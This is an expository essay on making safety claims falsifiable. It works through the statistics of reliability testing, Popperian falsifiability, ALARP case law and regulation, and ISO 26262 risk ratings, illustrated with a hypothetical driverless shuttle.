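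However, most safety claims are about probabilities, and a probability between 0 and 1 doesn't strictly rule out any series of events. A shuttle whose true rate is one injury per million kilometres could still injure ten people in its first week, although that would be astonishing. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper addressed this problem with a methodological rule that scientists should treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis prohibited them. The town could adopt such a rule by rejecting any claim under which there was less than a 5% chance of at least as many injuries as were observed. By that rule, the nine injured passengers in the trial refute the claim that the shuttle injures fewer than 3 passengers per 100,000 km.

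Nobody can apply the rule to a claim unless it states both a threshold and a period (or distance). If the claim is only that the shuttle is "acceptably safe", nobody can calculate how improbable any number of injuries that the town is likely to see would be if the claim were true. The claim is therefore unfalsifiable in principle, and only rewriting it would help. "Fewer than one death per billion kilometres over the shuttle's lifetime" states both, but it is untestable in practice because no shuttle will ever drive far enough to show that it is true.

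### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much testing a numerical claim needs. Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that failures are independent. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a run, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works for kilometres. The shuttle drove 150,000 km without injuring a pedestrian or cyclist, so the bound is 2 injuries per 100,000 km. The trial could therefore support a limit of 3 but not a limit of 1.

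Civil aviation often requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. To support that with 95% confidence, one unit would have to run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years, without failing. A thousand units running day and night would need 340 years. (The same arithmetic determines how far automated cars must drive before anyone can compare their death rate with that of human drivers.)

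Testers could easily refute such a claim if it were wildly false. If the claim were true, the device would have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing within its first 1,000 hours, so a failure in that time would be strong evidence against it. But a device with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times worse than claimed, would still have a 99% chance of getting through a 10,000-hour test. Passing a test that a company can afford is therefore hardly evidence for the claim.

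The difficulty extends beyond aircraft. Sandom points out that even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, would take more than ten years of continuous testing to demonstrate. That level allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so by the rule of three, 95% confidence would take 34 years of testing without a dangerous failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself contains a warning that ultra-high reliability will be very difficult to demonstrate through testing.

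### Two papers from 1993

Two pairs of researchers examined whether engineers could avoid this arithmetic. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers running one copy of a system that only just met this limit would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

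Even if engineers repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the rate of improvement, testing would usually still take too long. Butler and Finelli made this extrapolation using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing can be practical for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the required testing takes only 16 months. This exception doesn't cover flight control systems, which receive ten or more inputs every second.

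Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, took a Bayesian approach, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. Someone who begins with no opinion and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours. If they need even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe before the test begins that the program will run that long.

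Almost all the confidence therefore has to come from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini examined several. One is a development method with a good record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product fails to meet its target. Another source is having separate teams write several versions of the program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A third is mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that some applications need.

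They did not conclude that 10⁻⁹ was a silly requirement. If a system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met it, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems. So a requirement can be reasonable even though nobody can show before the system enters service that it has been met. Regulators have approved such systems anyway. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, although its head of avionics, quoted in *design for validation*, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software.

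In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after almost 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more testing, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the program that marks the test results is correct. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

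They also rejected the common reading that their work set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wanted more emphasis on how confident people should be in a claim. They argued that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, and is only weak evidence about whether its failure rate is below some small number. Like the claim about swans, "the braking software has no dangerous faults" is falsifiable, because one dangerous software failure would refute it. The developer would still have to justify being, say, 95% confident that the claim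 is true.

If nobody can support the strict claim, they suggest setting a less strict requirement, at least when a system first enters service. People can then debate openly whether to accept that risk. For the shuttle, the operator could claim only what its trial supports, and the town could decide whether that is enough for a first year.

### Herley on security

Computer security has a related problem. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute a claim that a system is insecure or that a particular defence is necessary. A successful attack can, however, refute a claim that a system is secure or that a set of defences is sufficient.

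No observation could refute the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be secure. To refute it, someone would have to find a shorter password that is secure, meaning that no attacker will ever guess it, and nobody can observe that because an attacker might guess it tomorrow. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but a defender of the rule can always reply that the attack has not happened yet. Useless measures therefore accumulate, because people have reason to add defences when new attacks appear but can never show by observation that an existing one is unnecessary.

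A claim that a measure merely "improves" security is not much better. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't show that lifeboats are useless. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. The conditions have to be definite, because a phrase like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" can be interpreted to fit any result.

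His argument applies only partly to safety. It depends on claims having no time limit, and a good safety claim has one. Suppose an engineer says that the shuttle needs a second radar to keep passenger falls below one per 100,000 km over two years. The operator could refute this by running the shuttle with one radar for two years and counting the falls. Accidents also usually involve no attacker who studies the defences and adapts, so past rates predict future ones better than they do in security.

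The argument applies almost unchanged to rare disasters, though. Suppose the second radar reduces deaths from one every 200 years to one every 400. Over ten years, the chance of no deaths would be about 95% without it and 97.5% with it, so the town could not tell from the number of deaths whether the radar was necessary.

"Acceptably safe" is in one respect even harder to refute than "secure", because one break-in shows that the defences were not sufficient, whereas an acceptably safe system can still have an unspecified number of accidents.

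### Safety work that could not have found a problem

A definite claim is of little use if the people who check it would approve the system whatever they found. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They find it in past accidents and in daily safety work.

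Bayesian arithmetic shows the problem with such activities. Suppose the town is 90% sure that the shuttle meets its injury limit and asks a committee to review it. If the committee approves every vehicle, the town should still be 90% sure after an approval. If it approves 95% of the vehicles that meet the limit and only 20% of those that don't, its approval should raise the town's confidence to about 98%. The first committee's approval gives no one a reason to change their belief. But both committees might hold equally long meetings and write equally thick reports, so people who don't know that the first approves everything will probably feel reassured.

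Philosophers call the missing property "sensitivity". *Beware of Safety*, a paper on the theory of knowledge in which "safety" is a property of beliefs, quotes Ernest Sosa's definition of a "sensitive" belief as one that the person would not have held if it had been false. A reviewer could similarly ask of each item in a safety case whether it would have looked different if the shuttle were dangerous. A test-track report with measured stopping distances probably would, but a certificate showing that the team attended a safety course would not.

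Expert opinion is harder to assess. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that people are more confident in an analysis when it draws on experts, when there are several of them, and when a formal technique is used to combine their answers. They ask whether this confidence is justified. Sandom describes how the reasoning can become circular. An engineer might guess that a sensor fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and enter the guess in a fault tree. The tree then gives a low total risk, which the engineer cites as a reason to think the shuttle is safe.

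### Immunizing moves

Evidence against a safety claim sometimes emerges anyway, usually from an accident. The operator can then protect the claim from refutation with an immunizing move, and the common ones all resemble something legitimate.

| Immunizing move | Example | Legitimate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an accident misuse or out of scope | A standing passenger falls, and the operator says she should have held the rail | The safety case already covered only passengers who hold on, and gave evidence that nearly all of them do |
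| Counting near misses as proof that the defences work | The shuttle stops half a metre from a child, and the annual report lists this as a success | The report also states how often the shuttle needed an emergency stop |
| Moving the threshold afterwards | Nine injured passengers become two, because the operator now counts only hospital admissions | The operator announces the new definition before the next trial and keeps publishing the old count |
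| Withholding the evidence | The operator publishes collisions but not its log of sudden stops | The log is confidential, but an independent auditor reads all of it |

Near misses are the most confusing case because they are evidence both for and against safety. An accident in 1979 badly damaged the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. Industry spokespeople took this to show how safe nuclear power is, while the public saw a serious accident. A near miss shows that the last defence worked after all the earlier ones had failed. If the shuttle's emergency brake prevents a collision 95% of the time, 20 emergencies a year will lead to about one collision a year, even if the operator reports every prevented collision as a success.

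An operator is also entitled to narrow its claim after an accident. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Popper and on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that mathematicians improve their theorems in response to counterexamples. It proposes that security claims should evolve in the same way. After the collision in low sun, the shuttle's operator could exclude the hour before sunset from the claim and keep the shuttle in the depot for that hour. The town would see that it had lost part of the service, and a similar collision at noon would count against the new claim. The operator's reply was an immunizing move because it left the claim as "acceptably safe" and kept the shuttle running at sunset. Narrowing a claim is easiest to distinguish from immunizing it if the operator has stated in advance which observations would refute the claim.

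Evidence can also be missing because nobody has collected it. Littlewood and Strigini complain that this is true of data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" about software turns out to be false. Until somebody collects that data, a developer can cite a proof as strong evidence with no risk of being contradicted by the track record of such proofs.

### Fallible is not the same as falsifiable

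Defenders of safety cases might answer that nobody promised certainty. Kaas and Habli argue that a safety case supports a claim to know that a system is acceptably safe, and that this knowledge is fallible, meaning that people can be justified in believing the system is acceptably safe even though that belief may turn out to be false. To count as knowledge, the belief must also come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding good test results.

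This is a sensible account of what a safety case can achieve, and it explains why one accident doesn't necessarily mean the engineers were careless. But someone can admit that a claim may be false without saying what evidence would refute it. For example, the shuttle's operator could acknowledge uncertainty in every annual report and still explain away every collision.

Requiring reliability doesn't fully solve the problem either. If 99 out of 100 systems in an industry are acceptably safe, an inspector who approves all of them without looking is right 99% of the time. By that measure the process is highly reliable, but it misses every dangerous system. A safety case therefore needs sensitive evidence as well as a process that is usually right.

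### A search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give a more demanding answer in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. They want the justification for deploying a system to be "indefeasible". A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the argument for it. Developers have to search vigorously for defeaters, partly to counter their own confirmation bias, and record how they resolved each one. They may stop searching when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

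An indefeasible claim and an unfalsifiable one can look alike, because in both cases the owner expects no new information to change the verdict, though for opposite reasons. Take the claim that every shuttle door opens by hand from the inside when the power fails. Somebody suggests that the seals might freeze, so the engineers chill a shuttle to −20°C. A door sticks, and the claim is false. They replace the seals, test again and move on to the next doubt. By the end, they expect no surprises because they have looked for them with tests that could have refuted the claim. The operator who explains away collisions is just as confident, but only because it accepts nothing as evidence against its claim.

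The word "credible" brings the standard closer to being impossible to refute, because the developers and evaluators have to judge which doubts deserve investigation. Sandom cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a natural disaster disabled both the external power supply and the emergency generators in 2011. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already described almost exactly this kind of failure, with a storm as the cause. Sandom concedes that the example relies partly on hindsight, and that engineers normally deal only with credible events. But a team that had dismissed Perrow's scenario as not credible could have sincerely believed that its case was indefeasible.

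Residual doubts can also make a safety claim impossible to refute. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers can't resolve every doubt. If a system can tolerate two faults, somebody may ask what happens if there are three. The developers then estimate the likelihood and consequences, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision. After an accident with three faults, they could say that the safety case had always allowed for it, much as the shuttle's operator did. If they recorded only that the risk was "acceptable", the accident can't refute their claim. But if they estimated that such an accident would happen once in 10,000 years and it happens in the second year, it counts against their estimate, which gave only about a 0.02% chance of an accident that soon.

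It is also hard to show that a search was thorough. If ten equally skilled reviewers, working independently, find no new defeater, the chance that an eleventh would find one could still be as high as 26%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The lack of overlap between the two reviewers' findings in the study by Greenwell and colleagues suggests that real reviewers may do worse.

For these reasons, it helps to attach a degree of confidence to the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a method for calculating how much confidence an argument provides. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies their general approach to the most capable AI models, because developers often can't assert unequivocally that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable risk". A developer who reports 90% confidence in such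 a claim has at least conceded that new information might change the verdict, but readers can't tell from the number what that information would be.

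## Court rulings and regulators' guidance on "reasonably practicable"

Engineers in Britain often explain "acceptably safe" as meaning that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as Hawkins did for his insulin pump. ALARP has an advantage over most definitions of safety because it is a legal test. Judges have decided whether particular mines and factories met it, and regulators have told their inspectors how to apply it.

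### A miner's death and the burden of proof

The Court of Appeal gave the leading explanation of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the law excused the Board, as the mine's owner, only if preventing the collapse had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every roadway in its mines. But the court asked how the cost of securing that one roadway compared with the danger there, and the Board had not shown this.

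Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, meaning that the risk is insignificant by comparison.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, still uses his words as the definition in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*. HSE presumes that the duty holder will adopt a safety measure, even one that costs more than its benefits are worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. HSE says there is no simple formula for cases in between.

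The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Under section 40, an employer on trial must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The shuttle's operator would therefore have to explain in court why it had left out a second radar, even if nobody had proved the shuttle unsafe.

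The European Commission thought the phrase "reasonably practicable" in British law gave employers too much discretion. It argued that a European directive made employers responsible for their workers' safety whatever the cost, with narrow exceptions for unforeseeable events. In 2007, the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that the wording breached the directive. The ruling allowed Britain to keep the phrase but did not make it more precise.

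### Three bands of risk

By itself, ALARP sets no upper limit on risk. If nobody can find an affordable way to make a very dangerous machine safer, its risk is already as low as reasonably practicable. HSE addressed this in 1988 with its Tolerability of Risk framework, which it wrote for nuclear power stations and later extended to other industries. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, the framework has three bands:

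- If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost.
- If a risk is tolerable only if ALARP, the operator must show that further measures would be grossly disproportionate.
- If a risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice is normally enough.

For members of the public, HSE drew the boundaries at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A reviewer can compare an estimate with these numbers, which isn't possible with a phrase like "acceptably safe". The numbers can also become stricter as regulators translate them into other units. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) traces how the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) turned the lower boundary into a radiation dose. Under the standard model, each sievert raises a person's risk of death by 5 percentage points, so a risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts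 a year. The average person in the UK already receives more than a hundred times that dose.

Even once a dose is down to 0.02 millisieverts, a nuclear operator must reduce it further if that is reasonably practicable, although ONR's inspectors normally look no further below that level. Being in the lowest band and having a risk that is ALARP are therefore separate claims, and a safety case that supports one does not necessarily support the other.

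### One test or two

HSE treats ALARP and SFAIRP as interchangeable, except in formal legal documents, which must use the correct statutory phrase. Some engineers disagree, particularly in Australia, where the model safety law also uses "so far as is reasonably practicable". They object that ALARP directs attention to a level of risk, whereas the law is about precautions. Miller, a British safety engineer, gives them some support in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019), pointing out that the law does not require anyone to quantify or rank risks and does not mention "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable" risks.

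HSE reads the two phrases as equivalent, so the shuttle's risk is as low as reasonably practicable if and only if its operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. But an operator who thinks of ALARP as a level of risk might calculate a risk of 1 in 2 million, see that this is in the lowest band, and stop. An operator who thinks about precautions would notice that a £500 mirror would let the attendant see the rear door. The second approach is closer to what the law requires, but the word "ALARP" in a safety case doesn't show which approach the operator took.

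### How much is gross?

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from its hazardous installations division, told inspectors that the disproportion "must always be gross", but that HSE's own principles did not define "gross". It still gave them rough numbers. Inspectors were to divide the cost of a measure by the value of preventing the deaths it would avert, then compare the result with a disproportion factor. The factor was at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable risks. Between those levels, the choice of factor was left to professional judgement. HSE has withdrawn this guidance too, but Fingleton reports that the nuclear industry still uses factors of 10 and 1 at its equivalent boundaries.

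In the earlier example, a second radar would reduce the shuttle's deaths from one every 200 years to one every 400. Over a ten-year service life, it would prevent 0.025 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £50,000. The radar costs £200,000, four times the benefit. With a factor of 10, the operator must spend up to £500,000, so it has to fit the radar. With a factor of 1, the limit is £50,000, so it may refuse.

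Which factor applies depends on the risk to the person most exposed. Say this is the school crossing attendant, whose yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000, between the two boundaries. HSE's guidance for chemical sites admitted that it was unclear how the factor should change with risk. Two simple ways to fill in the gap give opposite verdicts:

| Basis for the factor | Factor | Most the operator must spend | Second radar at £200,000 |
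|---|---|---|---|
| Lower boundary | 1 | £50,000 | Operator may refuse |
| Attendant's risk, if the factor rises in a straight line with risk | About 1.8 | About £90,000 | Operator may refuse |
| Attendant's risk, if each tenfold increase in risk adds the same amount | 5.5 | £275,000 | Operator must fit it |
| Upper boundary | 10 | £500,000 | Operator must fit it |

Two reviewers could therefore agree about the radar, the attendant and both boundaries, and still disagree about whether the shuttle's risk is ALARP. They would probably disagree about the inputs as well. HSE warned inspectors that estimates of accident frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the radar would prevent five times as many deaths as the operator thinks, its benefits exceed its cost, and the operator must fit it whichever of these disproportion factors applies.

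Economists object to any factor above 1. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain in *ALARP* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies a safety measure only if it costs no more than its benefits are worth. The "gross disproportion" test can require measures that cost substantially more, and they try to resolve this apparent conflict.

The two rules differ less if the factor makes up for benefits that the calculation leaves out. The radar calculation counts only deaths. If the injuries the radar prevents were worth another £150,000, its benefits would equal its cost, and an economist would recommend fitting it too. Uncertainty may justify a slightly higher factor, since HSE noted that a ratio of 2 might not differ significantly from 1. But the employer need only prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, so uncertainty alone would hardly justify a factor of 10.

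Fairness is probably the strongest reason for a high factor near the intolerable boundary. An attendant who already bears a risk of 1 in 10,000 seems to have a better claim to protection than a thousand passengers who share the same total risk. But this is a value judgement, and an operator who makes it should state which factor it used.

### "An unjustified gloss"

It is also disputed whether the disproportion has to be gross. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the Supreme Court considered claims from people whose hearing had suffered in noisy knitting factories. Most of the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels, and a 1972 official code had recommended a limit of 90. The court found for the employers by three votes to two. The majority also held that whether a workplace was "safe" under the Factories Act 1961 depended on the knowledge and standards of the time, so the same noise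 could be safe in one decade and unsafe in another.

Lord Mance wrote in his judgment that the phrase "gross disproportion" was "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which required the employer only to do everything reasonably practicable. According to Fingleton, people disagree about whether this comment binds other courts. HSE's guide to ALARP, last updated in 2023, still uses the stricter test of gross disproportion. If Lord Mance is right, the shuttle's operator could argue that a radar costing four times its benefits is disproportionate and leave it out, but if HSE is right, the operator would have to show that four times is grossly disproportionate. Readers of a safety case that claims only that the risk is "ALARP" cannot tell which test its author applied.

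### Plans to rewrite the test

The prime minister asked Fingleton, an economist, to lead a review of nuclear regulation that would speed up projects without compromising safety. His report, published in November 2025, makes 47 recommendations, and three of them would change what an ALARP claim means for the nuclear industry:

- Recommendation 6 is that the government, not the regulators, should define which risks are tolerable. Risks at or below the broadly acceptable level would count as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".
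- Recommendation 7 is that regulators should revise their numerical targets to match, and make clear that their guidance is not a list of requirements.
- Recommendation 8 is that new legislation should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, taking account of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost, official guidance and whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity.

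Recommendation 6 would make ALARP claims easier to evaluate, because operators would mostly have to show that a risk is below a numerical threshold, rather than account for every possible precaution. Fingleton considered going further and setting a fixed level at which a risk would always count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that regulators could override. However, an operator below the threshold would have less reason to look for inexpensive precautions, such as a £500 mirror.

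Recommendation 8 might settle the argument about Lord Mance's comment, but it would not make the test much more definite. Two reviewers could consider all six factors and still weigh them differently, and "proportionate" is no more precise than "reasonable". Australia's model law already defines "reasonably practicable" with a similar list, which includes whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk", but it doesn't specify how large the disproportion must be.

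In March 2026 the UK government published *Building our nuclear nation*, its response to the review. The government promised an expert panel, which would report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the three bands. The panel would not change HSE's general framework, its numerical boundaries or the legal dose limits. The government also noted that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate", and promised to define it in legislation. It planned to consult over the summer and finish by the end of 2026.

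The government's own summary of the test reverses cost and benefit. It says employers must take a measure provided that the benefit is not "grossly disproportionate" to the cost. Taken literally, this would excuse an operator from fitting a radar if the benefit far outweighed the cost. This is presumably a slip, but it shows how easily the existing test can be misstated, even by those redefining it. The government also promised that the change would not reduce protection for workers or the public. That promise will be difficult to keep if it adopts Recommendation 8 in full, because measures such as the shuttle's radar could be compulsory under a test of gross disproportion but optional under one of ordinary proportion.

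On 30 September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some key clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. In late November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) still described delays as a concern, although the government was keeping to its target of finishing all the reforms by the end of 2027.

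The regulator has moved faster than the government. ONR had published revised guidance on safety cases by mid-September, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It also consulted on new versions of the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) reports that the consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, with the final version due in December. The definitions behind the principles were apparently still overdue during the consultation.

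The United States may go further. American nuclear operators must keep radiation doses under fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a requirement similar to ALARP. In May 2025, the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider this requirement, and in July 2026 the Commission proposed dropping it. Without ALARA, an operator would mainly have to show that doses were below the limits, which is much easier to check. But the American limit for a member of the public, 1 millisievert a year, is 50 times the level at which ONR's inspectors normally stop looking for improvements. An operator just under that limit could then refuse to install even a cheap shield that would halve the dose.

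### Reasons instead of numbers

Miller thinks the disproportion factors are a distraction and that engineers have misunderstood Lord Justice Asquith, who spoke of a "computation" in 1949, long before anyone used computers to model industrial accidents. Miller accepts statistics where there is plenty of data, as for road accidents. But there are too few major industrial accidents to estimate their probability, so he regards the figures in most risk models as guesswork. He cites a study in which consultants' predictions of risk differed by four orders of magnitude. With that much variation, the cost-benefit ratio for the shuttle's radar could be anywhere from 0.04 to 400.

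Miller's main example is the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which a train passed a red signal and 31 people died. The railway had earlier rejected an automatic protection system that should have prevented the crash, partly because a cost-benefit analysis put the system's cost at 3.1 times its benefits. The public inquiry found the analysis sound. Miller objects that nobody seems to have asked whether 3.1 to 1 was a gross disproportion. By the rough numbers in HSE's withdrawn guidance, that ratio might have been grossly disproportionate for a risk close to broadly acceptable, but not for one close to intolerable.

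Miller also calculates that the system would have paid for itself by saving only four lives. This is less persuasive, because it counts the deaths after a crash, and he concedes that the crash could have been a coincidence. His stronger argument is that the average figures omitted the particular dangers of that signal. It stood on a curve, just beyond a low bridge, and equipment for electrifying another track partly hid it.

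Miller wants a "well-reasoned argument" instead of a ratio. He lists 11 things it should show, including that the operator has identified foreseeable hazards, that each barrier works against its intended hazards, and that the barriers don't share a common weakness. One example is the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people after steel became brittle with cold and broke. The company could have used a more expensive steel or relied on its operators to control the temperature. Miller doubts that anyone could calculate how often operators would make the mistakes that led to the explosion. But a review of the procedures could have found those mistakes, and engineers could then have added alarms or automatic shutdowns.

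This is good advice about rare events, and the arithmetic of testing for very low failure rates supports it. But Miller probably goes too far in arguing that courts would no longer admit calculations of this kind. He relies partly on guides to statistical evidence for judges and expert witnesses, which give advice and can't change the law. His method also keeps the vague part of the test. One of his 11 points is that the operator has applied all control measures unless they are "greatly disproportionate to the risk", judged by logic or society's expectations. He expects truly unreasonable measures, such as burying a nuclear power station deep underground, to be obvious to a court. A radar that costs four times its benefits is not an obvious case, so the operator has to choose a factor or leave the court to guess which one it had in mind.

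### What would refute an ALARP claim

An accident would not refute the claim that the shuttle's risk is ALARP. HSE includes the belief that ALARP means no accidents in its list of "fallacies", because some risk remains unless the activity stops. An ALARP claim therefore seems no easier to refute with an accident than a claim that the shuttle is "acceptably safe".

A claim that a risk is ALARP also means that every precaution the operator has left out would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A single counterexample refutes the claim. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE reduced the task to two questions that operators should ask themselves: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

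Nine passengers fell during the shuttle's trial. If a reviewer found that £3,000 worth of grab rails would have prevented half of the falls, and that the operator never considered them, this would show that the claim is false under any reasonable disproportion factor, without waiting for a death. By contrast, a reviewer who thinks the operator should have fitted the radar has found only a borderline case.

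For most ordinary risks, "good practice" makes the test more definite. HSE expects duty holders to follow relevant recognised practice or show that their alternative is at least as effective. But people can disagree about which practice is relevant. When Hitachi-GE proposed a boiling water reactor for Britain, some ONR inspectors cited a limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. ONR eventually accepted Hitachi-GE's original design. The shuttle's operator would find hardly any established practice for driverless buses.

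The list of possible precautions depends on who draws it up. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance for hazardous installations, risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) if neither the inspectors nor the operator could identify any further measure that looked reasonable. This may be a demanding test in an old industry, where engineers have been comparing precautions for decades, but in a new industry a risk could count as ALARP because nobody had yet thought of a reasonable precaution.

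Only a court can finally decide whether a precaution was reasonably practicable, and it usually does so after someone has been hurt. Until then, an engineer who claims a risk is ALARP is partly predicting what a judge would decide, with few precedents as a guide. Miller notes that the courts have never tested the probability calculations that operators of major hazard sites use. The shuttle's operator could still make its prediction easy to check by listing the measures it considered, with the cost and estimated benefit of each, stating the factor it used to reject some of them, and inviting the town to name any it missed.

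## "Absence of unreasonable risk" in vehicle standards and law

The shuttle's operator could use the car industry's definition of safety instead of predicting what a judge would call "reasonably practicable". The main road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and American law has used similar words since 1966. Neither the standards nor the law gives a numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so manufacturers, courts and regulators have had to work out what it means.

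### A definition without a number

ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing injuries from faults in vehicles' electrical and electronic systems. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Unlike the ISO/IEC guide, it counts only injury to people as harm.

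Like that guide, the definition makes safety depend on a society's values. It doesn't specify which society, how a manufacturer should find out what that society judges unacceptable, or what makes a moral concept "valid". "Unreasonable risk" therefore fails the two-reviewer test, just as "acceptably safe" does.

### How a hazard gets its rating

ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), instead of a tolerable accident rate. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. According to Kugler Maag, a German consultancy, severity runs from S0 to S3 and exposure from E0 to E4. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the people involved could prevent the injury.

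Suppose a software fault could make the shuttle brake at full force for no reason. A standing passenger could break a hip, so the engineers choose S2. Passengers stand on most trips, so exposure is E4. The shuttle has no driver and a passenger has no time to react, so controllability is C3, the worst rating. If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding up the digits. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. These ratings add up to 9, so the hazard gets level C.

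A reviewer who thought a frail hospital patient could die from the fall would choose S3 and arrive at level D. Another who expected nearly everyone to be holding a rail might choose C2 and arrive at level B.

O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications*, a textbook chapter, explains that engineers use the level to look up requirements, for instance on how to test the software and how independent the assessors must be. They don't use these ratings to calculate a value for the risk. ISO says the requirements apply "to avoid unreasonable residual risk", so a manufacturer that has met them all may easily conclude that any remaining risk is reasonable.

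The level therefore determines how rigorously engineers must develop the braking system, but not how often passengers may fall. The standard has target values for random hardware failures (fewer than one per 10 million hours at level C), but these don't cover software faults. Two suppliers could both follow every level C requirement while one's software causes needless stops 100 times as often as the other's.

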